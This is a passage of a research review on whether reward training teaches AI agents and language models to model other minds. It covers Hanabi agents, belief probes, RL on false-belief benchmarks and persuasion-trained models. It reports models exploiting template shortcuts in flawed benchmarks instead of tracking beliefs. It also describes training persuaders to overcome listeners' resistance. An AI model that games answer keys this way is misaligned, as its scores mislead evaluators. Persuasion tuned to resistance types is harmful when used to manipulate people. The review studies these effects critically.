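Rabinowitz and colleagues used supervised training to teach a network to predict the moves of simulated agents. The network passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, having learned that agents with a limited view can act on false beliefs. It saw the whole grid and took no actions itself. A network can therefore learn about false beliefs by predicting behaviour, which matters for language models because they also start by learning to predict. The result doesn't show that rewarding an agent for its own actions would have the same effect.

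Other researchers used the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together, the players build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. A player can use one of a few shared tokens to give a hint, naming a colour or number and pointing out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal content. For example, if a partner uses a scarce token to point out a single card, that card can probably be played now.

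Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, gave agents an extra reward for informative hints:

reward = distance between the partner's belief and the truth before the hint − distance after it

This is a belief-based reward whose target is the truth. The software estimates the partner's belief with a formula, from the cards the partner can see and the hints so far. Giving agents these estimates as an extra input didn't improve their play, but adding the reward did. In five-player games the average score rose from 15.3 with a standard method to 18.5 with the reward, and in two-player games from 20.6 to 21.4. Scores fell sharply when the researchers gave the reward too much weight. They suspect the agents used up their hints revealing each other's hands and neglected the stacks. The reward thus helped agents use a model of the partner's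 belief, but the researchers had supplied that model, and the agents played only with copies of themselves.

*Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021) also relied on supervision. Its agents learned to estimate what their partners believed about them because the partners disclosed a simplified version of those beliefs during training. These agents did much better than others when the researchers regrouped them with different partners, so explicitly modeling a partner's beliefs may help agents adapt to new partners.

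Oguntola and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting other agents' beliefs. They described this approach as the reverse of solving a task and hoping that a theory of mind results. The agents learned first-order beliefs about the world from correct labels, and the researchers prevented the reward from altering those beliefs. The reward also helped the adversary when only the adversary received it. The adversary's average score rose from −15.2 to −14.0, and the team's fell from 2.2 to 1.6.

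Researchers have continued to supply the mental states that agents learn to represent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains its network on correct labels for a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. Such work is good evidence that modeling other minds helps agents, but little evidence that reward alone teaches them to do it.

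### Private conventions

Self-play can produce agents that cooperate well with their own copies but badly with other agents. Suppose two copies of a Hanabi agent learn to use the hint "red" to mean "play your newest card". Another pair, trained from a different random start, might use it to mean "discard your oldest card". Each pair does well, but a mixed pair does badly. Researchers detect this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs.

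Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, report such scores for one kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked V2 and one version of the card game Yokai:

| Agents | Overcooked V2, own partner | Overcooked V2, new partner | Yokai, own partner | Yokai, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
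| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

In another kitchen, the self-play agents' score fell from 145 to −81. We would expect this from the value of information. An agent trained with copies of itself meets only one type of partner, so it gains nothing by working out how that partner interprets hints. It may still infer a lot from a hint, but only when the hint follows the code the copies have settled on. Language models that play hidden-role games against copies of themselves run a similar risk.

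Other-Play, a training method from 2020, removes the reward for arbitrary codes. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the trainer can relabel them at random for one player. A code that gives red a special meaning then stops working, and agents earn rewards only for conventions that still work after the relabelling. Agents trained this way also did better with human partners than self-play agents. But someone has to specify in advance which features of the game are interchangeable, and the gain can be small, as in Overcooked. Success with partners from other training runs also doesn't guarantee success with other kinds of partner. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use and had them write programs to play the game. These programs scored lower than the best existing agents when paired with partners from other runs, but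 higher when paired with a bot that follows the human conventions.

Self-play doesn't always fail this way. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learned by self-play from a more abstract representation of the game and cooperated well with unfamiliar agents, including some built with quite different methods. As with the food game, the format of the input made a large difference.

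Agents can also learn to read a partner's intentions if training builds up this ability in stages. In Off-Belief Learning, first-level agents interpret a partner's past moves as if they were random, so a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content. Second-level agents interpret hints as if they came from a first-level partner, and so on, much like the orders of reasoning in De Weerd and colleagues' simulations. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) compared how often the cards that agents played failed with how often they would be expected to fail given only the visible cards and the literal hints.

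At the first level, the expected failure rate was 7.8% and the actual rate was 1.6 points lower. At the highest of five levels, the expected rate was 24.1% and the actual rate was 21.7 points lower, because agents played cards that looked risky on a literal reading but were nearly always safe to play. For pairs of humans, the gap between expected and actual rates was 26.2 points. The gap shows that the partner's choice of hints carried extra information. It doesn't show that the player understood why the partner chose them, since a gap would appear even if the partner just tended to point out playable cards.

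A language model wrote the programs in the table's last row and revised them using only the results of self-play. Chirra and colleagues asked the model for programs that would cooperate with unknown partners, and some of these modelled the partner's responses or formed conventions during play. Programs written by different developers' models were also compatible, so compatibility did not depend on one model producing the same strategy each time. This suggests that language models can supply much of what self-play agents lack, without any reward for adapting to varied partners. It also makes it harder to attribute the same skill to a social reward added later.

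### Finding a belief inside a network

Because a shortcut can produce the same behaviour as mentalizing, researchers also look inside the network with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about a situation, such as whether the dominant agent could see the food, from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Researchers record the activations in many situations, label each situation with the fact, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the probe also works in situations left out of the fitting, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

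Labash and colleagues probed the networks of four types of agent for whether the dominant agent saw the food. The probes were reliable for three types, though only one type had learned to play well. The information was clearer in the middle layers than in the raw input, so the networks had apparently computed it. But two types contained the information and used it poorly, so a successful probe doesn't show that a belief affects behaviour.

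Testing this requires an intervention. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers then run the model on a sentence in which the believed colour is red, and copy a small part of the activations from that run into the first. If the answer changes to "red", that part carries the believed colour and the model uses it to answer.

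Probes and interventions can give different results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model gpt-oss-20b as it looked for a key and a door in a small maze. Before the model began to reason, probes could detect with 100% accuracy whether it held the key. Yet editing easily readable activations during its reasoning had little effect on its next move, while inserting reasoning text from another decision strongly redirected it. The study tested beliefs about the model's own surroundings, but a belief about a listener could also be easy to read and have little influence on what the model says.

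### What language models represent

Language models represent characters' beliefs in ways that affect their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which probes on two small models could separately detect what a character believed and what was true in the story. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes hadn't been fitted to. The representations of belief became more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But irrelevant changes of wording disrupted the representations of belief more than those of what was true. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found readable beliefs in a model that processes video.

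More recent studies have worked out some of the steps models use to track beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another fills a different one with coffee. They found that the model labels characters, objects and drinks by order of mention, and uses these labels to look up the right drink when asked about a character's belief. In one test where the correct answer was "coffee", the researchers inserted an activation from another story, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. The model then answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, because the activation carried a pointer to "the first drink". If the story specifies that one character can watch the other, the model uses a further lookup to retrieve what the other one did.

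Steele and colleagues found that models with about seven billion parameters store what a character believes and what is true in the same way, and use a separate mechanism to select which one a question is about. Changing the stored colour affected answers about reality roughly as much as answers about belief. The ability to infer a character's belief from what the character had seen appeared between three and seven billion parameters, in models that had received no social reward for it.

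These mechanisms may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave a model three kinds of problem. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third, a copy of a list in Python keeps its old value after the original changes. In all three, largely the same attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, detected that the belief, photograph or copy was out of date.

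The researchers then tried to change the model's answers about Alice's belief by adding the activation pattern that marks something as out of date. The pattern from belief stories shifted the answer scores by 20.9, the one from photograph stories by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Psychologists use outdated photographs as a control for false-belief tests because they require no reasoning about minds. These results don't exclude additional belief-specific mechanisms. But if a model gets better at false-belief questions after social training, researchers should check whether it has improved just as much on outdated photographs.

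No published study appears to compare a model's internal representations of others' beliefs before and after training on a social reward. Steele and colleagues compare base models with an instruction-tuned one, but instruction tuning does not reward a model for predicting or changing anyone's beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether later training sharpens the heads they found. Zhang and colleagues compare only how models play before and after training on hidden-role games.

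Researchers could run this comparison on open models by applying the same probes and interventions to a persuader before and after its training. They would do the same with a control model trained on a reward that involves no other agent, such as one for solving math problems. If the persuasion reward had taught mentalizing, altering what the model represents about a listener's beliefs should change its arguments more after training than before, even with unfamiliar listeners. If the model had only learned a few effective phrases, it would keep using them regardless of how it represented the listener's beliefs.

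## Does rewarding correct answers about mental states generalize?

The most direct way to reward mentalizing is to ask a model what the people in a story believe and reward correct answers. This is the simplest kind of inference reward. Researchers also use these rewards in hidden-role games, and they train bargaining models on written reasoning about the other side. If mentalizing does not generalize even when it is rewarded directly, there is less reason to expect it to generalize when models are rewarded for persuading or winning.

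In a typical question, Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan might be in a playroom with a melon in a blue crate. Anna leaves, Ben moves the melon to a red box and leaves, and then Carla moves it to a green drawer. Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the melon is? The answer to this fourth-order question is the blue crate, because Anna left before anyone moved the melon.

### Better scores on the practised tests

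In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on three sets of questions. Hi-ToM contains stories built from templates, like the one about the melon. FANToM contains everyday conversations that people join and leave, so some miss part of what the others say. ExploreToM contains stories that a search program picked because language models found them hard. They trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of the three sets, with 900 training questions per set. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correctly formatted one earned 0.1.

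They also held out a fourth set, OpenToM, which contains longer stories written by language models on the Sally-Anne pattern, and FANToM's list questions, which ask for the names of everyone who knows a given fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven versions and for the untrained model when told to reason step by step.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
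|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each version improved greatly on the kinds of question it was trained on but hardly at all on the others. All seven scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, which is about as much variation as chance would produce on 600 questions.

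The results on FANToM are the most informative. After training on FANToM alone, the model's score on two-option questions rose from 27.0% to 91.5%, but its score on listing the people who know something fell slightly. A model that had learned to track who heard what should have improved on both. The untrained model's 27.0% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have consistently preferred the wrong option, and much of the gain may have come from reversing that preference.

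During training, scores sometimes improved on tests the models had not practised. But in a later version of the study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), Sarangi and Salam report that these improvements were unpredictable and did not extend to other unpractised tests.

### Why the harder questions became easier

Sarangi and Salam also trained versions on particular orders of belief within Hi-ToM:

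| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The version trained on first- to third-order questions did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, and worst on first-order ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone nearly halved the score on first-order ones. A person who could work out what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks could easily work out what Anna thinks. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was exploiting some pattern in the templates.

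Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern in Hi-ToM questions. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first-named person left. In the melon story, a model can use this rule to answer "the blue crate" without considering Ben, Carla or Dan. The rule gives the correct answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

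The rule works in the melon story because a single event settles every layer of the question. Anna last saw the melon in the crate, so she thinks it is there and that everyone else thinks so too. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as truly fourth-order only if four different events settle its four layers. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions meet this standard. At second order, 6.6% of the ExploreToM questions checked qualify, as do 36.2% of those in ToMi, an older set of template stories.

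Extra nesting also gives a model more ways to be right for the wrong reason. In 50% of Hi-ToM's first-order questions, the correct answer is where the object ends up. In 85% of its fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches either that place or the answer to a less deeply nested question. Hi-ToM also contains errors. It includes every question twice, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers.

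### An audit of eight tests

Zhong and colleagues searched for shortcuts in eight sets of questions. They showed a language model a sample of questions with answers and asked it for rules that might produce the answers without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same set. A set failed if a rule beat both guessing and always choosing the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points, or if surface features such as the length of an option were too closely associated with the correct answer.

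Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi all have shortcuts, and they include all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets. Many ExploreToM questions ask about a room, and naming the only room that the story mentions or emphasizes is right 98% of the time. For the other questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, these rules answer 87% of ExploreToM questions correctly. In FANToM, answering "yes" to "Does Bob know...?" whenever Bob's name appears in a shortened version of the conversation is right 85% of the time.

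The audit is a little harsh on ToMi. One of the "shortcuts" it identifies is to name the last container whenever a question asks where something "really" is, but that is the correct way to answer. The rule does show that ToMi's overall score is a poor measure of mentalizing, but it doesn't help with the questions about beliefs.

Training on flawed questions can make a model worse at answering other questions. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on ExploreToM, its score there rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Sarangi and Salam found almost the same fall, from 44.4% to 37.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM hurt performance similarly, so the questions are a more likely cause than the reward. Language models acting as judges also rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning lower after the training, at 1.0 out of 10 compared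 with 4.5 before.

### Training on cleaner questions

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four sets that had passed the audit, including OpenToM. After reinforcement learning on about 2,800 OpenToM questions, the Qwen model's score on other OpenToM questions rose from 46.4% to 89.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers reached 83.1%. Both methods scored 95.0% on first-order questions, but on second-order questions reinforcement learning scored 87.7% and supervised fine-tuning 77.3%.

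The training and test questions in that comparison were of the same kind. The next table shows what happened when they differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM, households | The same, in hospitals, museums and airports | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
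| MMToM, apartment | MMToM, five new settings | 47.8 | 69.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

ToMATO consists of conversations between role-playing language models, and MMToM adds video to its stories. The gains from reinforcement learning are large in the first four rows, where the new questions come from the same set or are rewritten from it. The change of setting is a mild test because GPT-5 rewrote the OpenToM stories but kept their logic, so a rule that worked in a kitchen would still work in a hospital.

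In the last two rows, where the model is tested on a different set from the one it was trained on, the gains are 2.9 and 9.0 points. The larger gain is hard to interpret because ExploreToM failed the audit. The model may have become better at inferring mental states, or just better at picking out the only room the story mentions. But supervised fine-tuning on the same questions lowered the ToMATO score by more than ten points, so the model did learn something from the reward that it didn't learn from imitating the answers.

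Zhong and colleagues also changed a few words in each story to flip the correct answer, for example replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the score of the model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while the fine-tuned model's score fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The fine-tuned model's drop suggests that OpenToM has cues of its own that the audit did not detect.

### Why the two studies disagree

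Sarangi and Salam conclude that the training does not generalize, while Zhong and colleagues call their results robust, although both groups started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. Zhong and colleagues' 89.1% on OpenToM comes from a model trained on OpenToM, whereas Sarangi and Salam's models had never seen it. On datasets not used in training, Sarangi and Salam found changes of between −2.3 and +2.6 points, measured on OpenToM, and Zhong and colleagues found gains of 2.9 and 9.0 points. These results are much closer together than the scores of 59% and 89%.

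The quality of the training questions probably explains much of the remaining difference, since training on ExploreToM hurt performance in both studies. But Zhong and colleagues also used about three times as many questions as Sarangi and Salam used from any one set, and a learning rate 40 times as high. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model. A cleaner comparison would be to train one model on OpenToM and another on ExploreToM with identical settings, then test both on ToMATO.

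The measured gain also depends on how the untrained model is prompted. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score on FANToM's list questions from 29.6% to 43.0%. Compared with the lower score, Sarangi and Salam's Hi-ToM model would appear to have gained 16 points from training on beliefs, but changing the prompt alone produced about 13 points.

Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) agree in *ToM-Synth* that practising on test questions teaches narrow habits. They instead generated 27,648 training questions by systematically combining features of social situations. Reinforcement learning on these questions improved models from several families on tests of mental states, emotional intelligence and social common sense. It also improved their math, science and logic, so part of the social improvement may come from better general reasoning. That would fit Sahin and colleagues' finding that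 models use largely the same attention heads for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs.

Other researchers have changed the reward. *Social-R1* (2026) rewards the steps of the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model with four billion parameters trained this way outscored the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on all eight social reasoning tests, some of which were unlike its training questions. *MindZero* (2026) rewards a model for the hypotheses about a person's mind that best explain the person's behaviour, so it doesn't need the flawed answer keys about mental states. However, a hypothesis can predict behaviour well without being true.

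### Does the written reasoning matter?

A reward for the final answer doesn't determine how the model reaches it. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on a mixture of ExploreToM and Hi-ToM questions up to third order. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 46.2%.

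The smaller models achieved this while writing much less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter, often just repeating the answer, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in models of up to three billion parameters. Their seven-billion-parameter models kept writing at length, and one, built for long inputs, explicitly tracked who had seen what.

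To test whether this reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues gave it to another model, GPT-4o-mini, along with the questions. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when they removed the reasoning's concluding sentence. Reasoning from the model with three billion parameters helped less, raising the score to 76.2%, or to 55.8% without the conclusion. But the remaining sentences may still have pointed to the right container, so the reasoning could be useful without following each person's beliefs.

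Supervised fine-tuning, which taught only the answers, did as well as reinforcement learning or slightly better in most of Lu and colleagues' tests. (It also cut the models' math scores almost to zero, while reinforcement learning did not.) Zhong and colleagues attribute this result to the flawed question sets. They too found supervised fine-tuning slightly ahead on ExploreToM, where a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer without written reasoning did best, at 96.1%. On OpenToM, the model trained to answer without reasoning scored only 78.7%, compared with 89.1% with reasoning. Written reasoning seems to help when models can't use an easy rule instead.

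*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more reasoning does not always improve accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in its longest responses. However, those errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of the 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) to which the researchers limited most models' output. Some of the errors may therefore be responses that were cut off before the model answered. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

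### How well current models track beliefs

You et al. built HopToM, a test in which every layer of a question depends on a different event. In September 2026 they gave it to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without extended reasoning, the four models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92.0% and 32.5%. With extended reasoning, the average was 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones.

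People also find these questions hard. Twenty volunteers, who could not reread the stories, scored 58.3% on first-order questions and 6.7% on fourth-order ones. A model that fails fourth-order questions may therefore still understand mental states well enough for most conversations.

Question format affected some scores more than question difficulty did. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 34.0% of questions correctly in its own words and 92.4% when choosing from seven options, a bigger difference than Zhong and colleagues' training made on OpenToM. The options made little difference for GPT-6 Sol, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with them. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) examines more than final answers by having models write out the beliefs of every relevant character.

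Many mistakes come from stopping too early in the chain of beliefs. Of the wrong answers that the open model Gemma 4 31B gave to fourth-order questions, 75% were correct for a less deeply nested question. Similarly, in the models Zhong et al. trained, about half of the genuine mistakes came from following the wrong person or object, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. You et al. had models record only who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and a simple program then worked out the nested beliefs. With extended reasoning, this raised the average score on fourth-order questions from 60.5% to 83.2%.

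Smaller open models can do poorly on much simpler questions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on false-belief stories, and only 34% responded differently depending on what the character knew.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would lead someone else to hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, human participants 55% and Claude Opus 4.1 36%.

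## What does rewarding persuasion teach a language model?

Models trained to answer questions about beliefs improve mainly on the kinds of question they were trained on. A model rewarded for persuasion is not asked what its listener thinks. Two systems, ToMAP and PROBE-RPO, provide the most detailed evidence on whether it learns to infer this anyway.

### How ToMAP measures agreement

Han and colleagues trained two persuaders with three billion parameters each, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2. The frozen listener was a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. The topics came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and the listener's instructions made it start out opposed. The balanced agreement score combines the listener's ratings of the claim and of its opposite, each from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree):

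agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A listener that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 scores 0.25, and one that fully agrees with both scores 0.5.

The reward is the change in this score, divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

reward for a rise = rise / (1 − agreement before)

reward for a fall = −fall / agreement before

A rise in agreement from 0.25 to 0.50 earns a reward of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, while a rise from 0.75 to 1.00 earns 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. Han and colleagues chose this scaling because they think it is harder to increase agreement that is already high. As a side effect, gains and losses no longer cancel out. If a listener goes from 0.50 to 0.75 and back, the persuader earns 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, even though the listener's agreement ends where it started. The persuader can't learn to plan such sequences, because training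 treats each turn as a separate task and rewards a message only for the change that immediately follows. For the same reason, the persuader gets no reward for asking a question whose answer helps two turns later.

### Reward with and without an opponent model

ToMAP adds two modules to this training. The persuader first lists reasons someone might have for opposing the claim. A small separate classifier then predicts how strongly the listener agrees with three of these reasons, and the persuader receives the predictions before it writes. In a debate about the US vice presidency, for example, the classifier might rate the listener's agreement at 7 out of 8 for the idea that the country needs someone ready to replace the president, but only 4 out of 8 for the idea that the vice president's casting vote in the Senate matters.

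The key control is a persuader trained on the same reward without the modules. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, after each side has spoken three times. Each figure for a listener is an average over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 listener (used in training) | Llama 3.1 listener | Phi-4 listener | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
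| Qwen, reward alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, reward and modules | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama, reward alone | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama, reward and modules | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.4 |

The Qwen persuader's average was 11.76 before training, 14.60 with the reward alone and 17.48 with the modules. This suggests that the reward alone did not give the persuader an equally useful model of its listener, because if it had, the predictions would have added little. The persuader may still have learned a weaker model of its own.

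The predicted attitudes seem to matter, so the modules probably do more than suggest topics to discuss. When Han and colleagues gave the Qwen persuader the opposing reasons without the predicted attitudes, it averaged only 11.9 points with the training listener, less than with the reward alone. Making the predictions more accurate hardly helped, however. The classifier was exactly right about 60% of the time, yet replacing its predictions with the listener's actual ratings only raised the average from 19.2 to 19.4. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier is reliable, but the persuader may instead make only rough use of the ratings. Researchers could check this by giving it a different listener's ratings.

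The untrained Qwen model could neither predict the listener's attitudes nor use predictions from separate modules. Asked directly, it chose the right rating out of five 21.65% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the modules' information to its prompt lowered the average attitude shift it produced from 8.44 to 8.18. After training with the reward, the same information made a large difference, so the reward taught the model to use information about the listener.

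However, the model apparently didn't learn to work this out itself. When Han and colleagues withheld the information from the fully trained persuader, its average fell from 19.19 to 14.47, about the same as with the reward alone. The unfamiliar prompt may have caused part of that fall.

### New listeners and longer conversations

Both persuaders trained on the reward alone did better with the Llama 3.1 listener, which neither had trained with. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the listener, reward alone lowered the Qwen persuader's shift on the ChangeMyView topics from 19.44 to 16.28 but raised the Llama persuader's from 18.86 to 25.69. Since both had the same reward and the same training partner, the difference must come from their starting models or from chance in training. If the Qwen persuader had learned a general skill at reading listeners, training should not have made it worse with a new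 one.

The modules also help with some listeners more than others. They restored the Qwen persuader's performance when the listener was Phi-4 but slightly reduced it when the listener was Llama 3.1. In a test with larger listeners, they raised the persuader's average from 7.7 to 12.1 with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and made no difference with GPT-4o-mini. The classifier learned from conversations with one Qwen model, so its predictions may fit other Qwen models best, although this doesn't explain the result with Phi-4.

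The persuader trained on reward alone also began to repeat itself. Late in training, up to 12% of the eight-token sequences in its messages overlapped with its previous turn, even though the reward included a small penalty for overlap above 10%. When Han and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns, this persuader's early progress stalled and then partly reversed. By the tenth turn, the persuader with modules was 11.86 points ahead of the untrained model and 10.64 ahead of the one trained on reward alone, so training on reward alone had added only about 1.2 points. This would make sense if the model had learned a few strong arguments but not how to tell which ones the listener had already rejected.

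### PROBE-RPO and the need for a final reward

PROBE-RPO, the system that Liu and colleagues built, gives its persuader no predictions about the listener. The persuader is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, and its frozen listener has fourteen billion. They meet in PersuArena, a collection of simulated conversations in which the listener has one of four hidden types of resistance:

- *Entrenched belief:* the listener is certain and wants evidence.
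- *Identity threat:* changing its mind would mean losing face.
- *Autonomy resistance:* it pushes back against pressure, however good the argument.
- *Ambivalent avoidance:* it is torn between competing wishes and avoids deciding.

In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. Her best argument is that the hospital's accreditation is at risk, but any hint of administrative motives makes him more stubborn.

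Three yes/no questions measure the listener's belief after each reply: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the reward for a turn is half the change in the mean of the three scores.

In one conversation, a lab manager wants a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The manager's third message proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The three scores go from −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96 to +0.99, −0.64 and +1.00, so the mean rises from −0.98 to 0.45 and the message earns about 0.72. Such jumps are typical. Scores tend to switch between extremes rather than change gradually, and in a check of training conversations, 83% were within 0.05 of −1 or +1.

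A persuader rewarded only for these changes could make a listener feel understood without asking for a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore add a final reward of 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model also adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy. The table shows, in percent, how conversations ended in 120 new scenarios.

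| Reward used in training | Accepted | Accepted conditionally | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Belief changes only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Decision only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Decision and judge | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Decision, judge and belief changes | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |

The full system scored 52.5%, well above the strongest alternative reward (35.8%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (25.8%), the best of the models without persuasion training. The exact gap is uncertain because each reward had one training run, and Liu and colleagues used the same 120 scenarios to pick the best version from several runs. The belief reward helps partly because it separates conversations with the same ending. Without it, all four conversations received identical rewards in 21% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those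 groups.

The belief reward is almost the same for full and conditional acceptance, because a listener that agrees conditionally has already changed its mind almost completely. Liu and colleagues labelled the moves in 5,108 of the persuaders' messages. Asking open questions about the listener's concerns was associated with the largest belief rewards but had no significant link to acceptance. Spelling out who would do what by when was associated with the largest increase in acceptance and the smallest belief rewards. When the researchers doubled the weight of the belief reward, listeners ended up just as favourable, but acceptance fell to 30.0%.

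### Does the persuader diagnose its listener?

PROBE-RPO's persuader asks about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening messages, then moves on to concrete plans and requests for commitment. Liu and colleagues say this pattern of diagnosing and then acting emerged from reinforcement learning. But the instructions for every persuader, trained or not, include the heading "Diagnose first", and the judge rewards asking questions before arguing. So the model may have learned to follow this advice more consistently instead of discovering the strategy on its own.

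A persuader that diagnosed its listeners would also argue differently with each type. Liu and colleagues report how the persuader's moves change from turn to turn, but they average over all four listener types. These averages are equally consistent with a fixed routine of asking about concerns, offering a detailed plan and requesting a decision. That routine could work well here because the listener is instructed to state each concern in plain language, so the persuader can answer the concern without working out what lies behind it.

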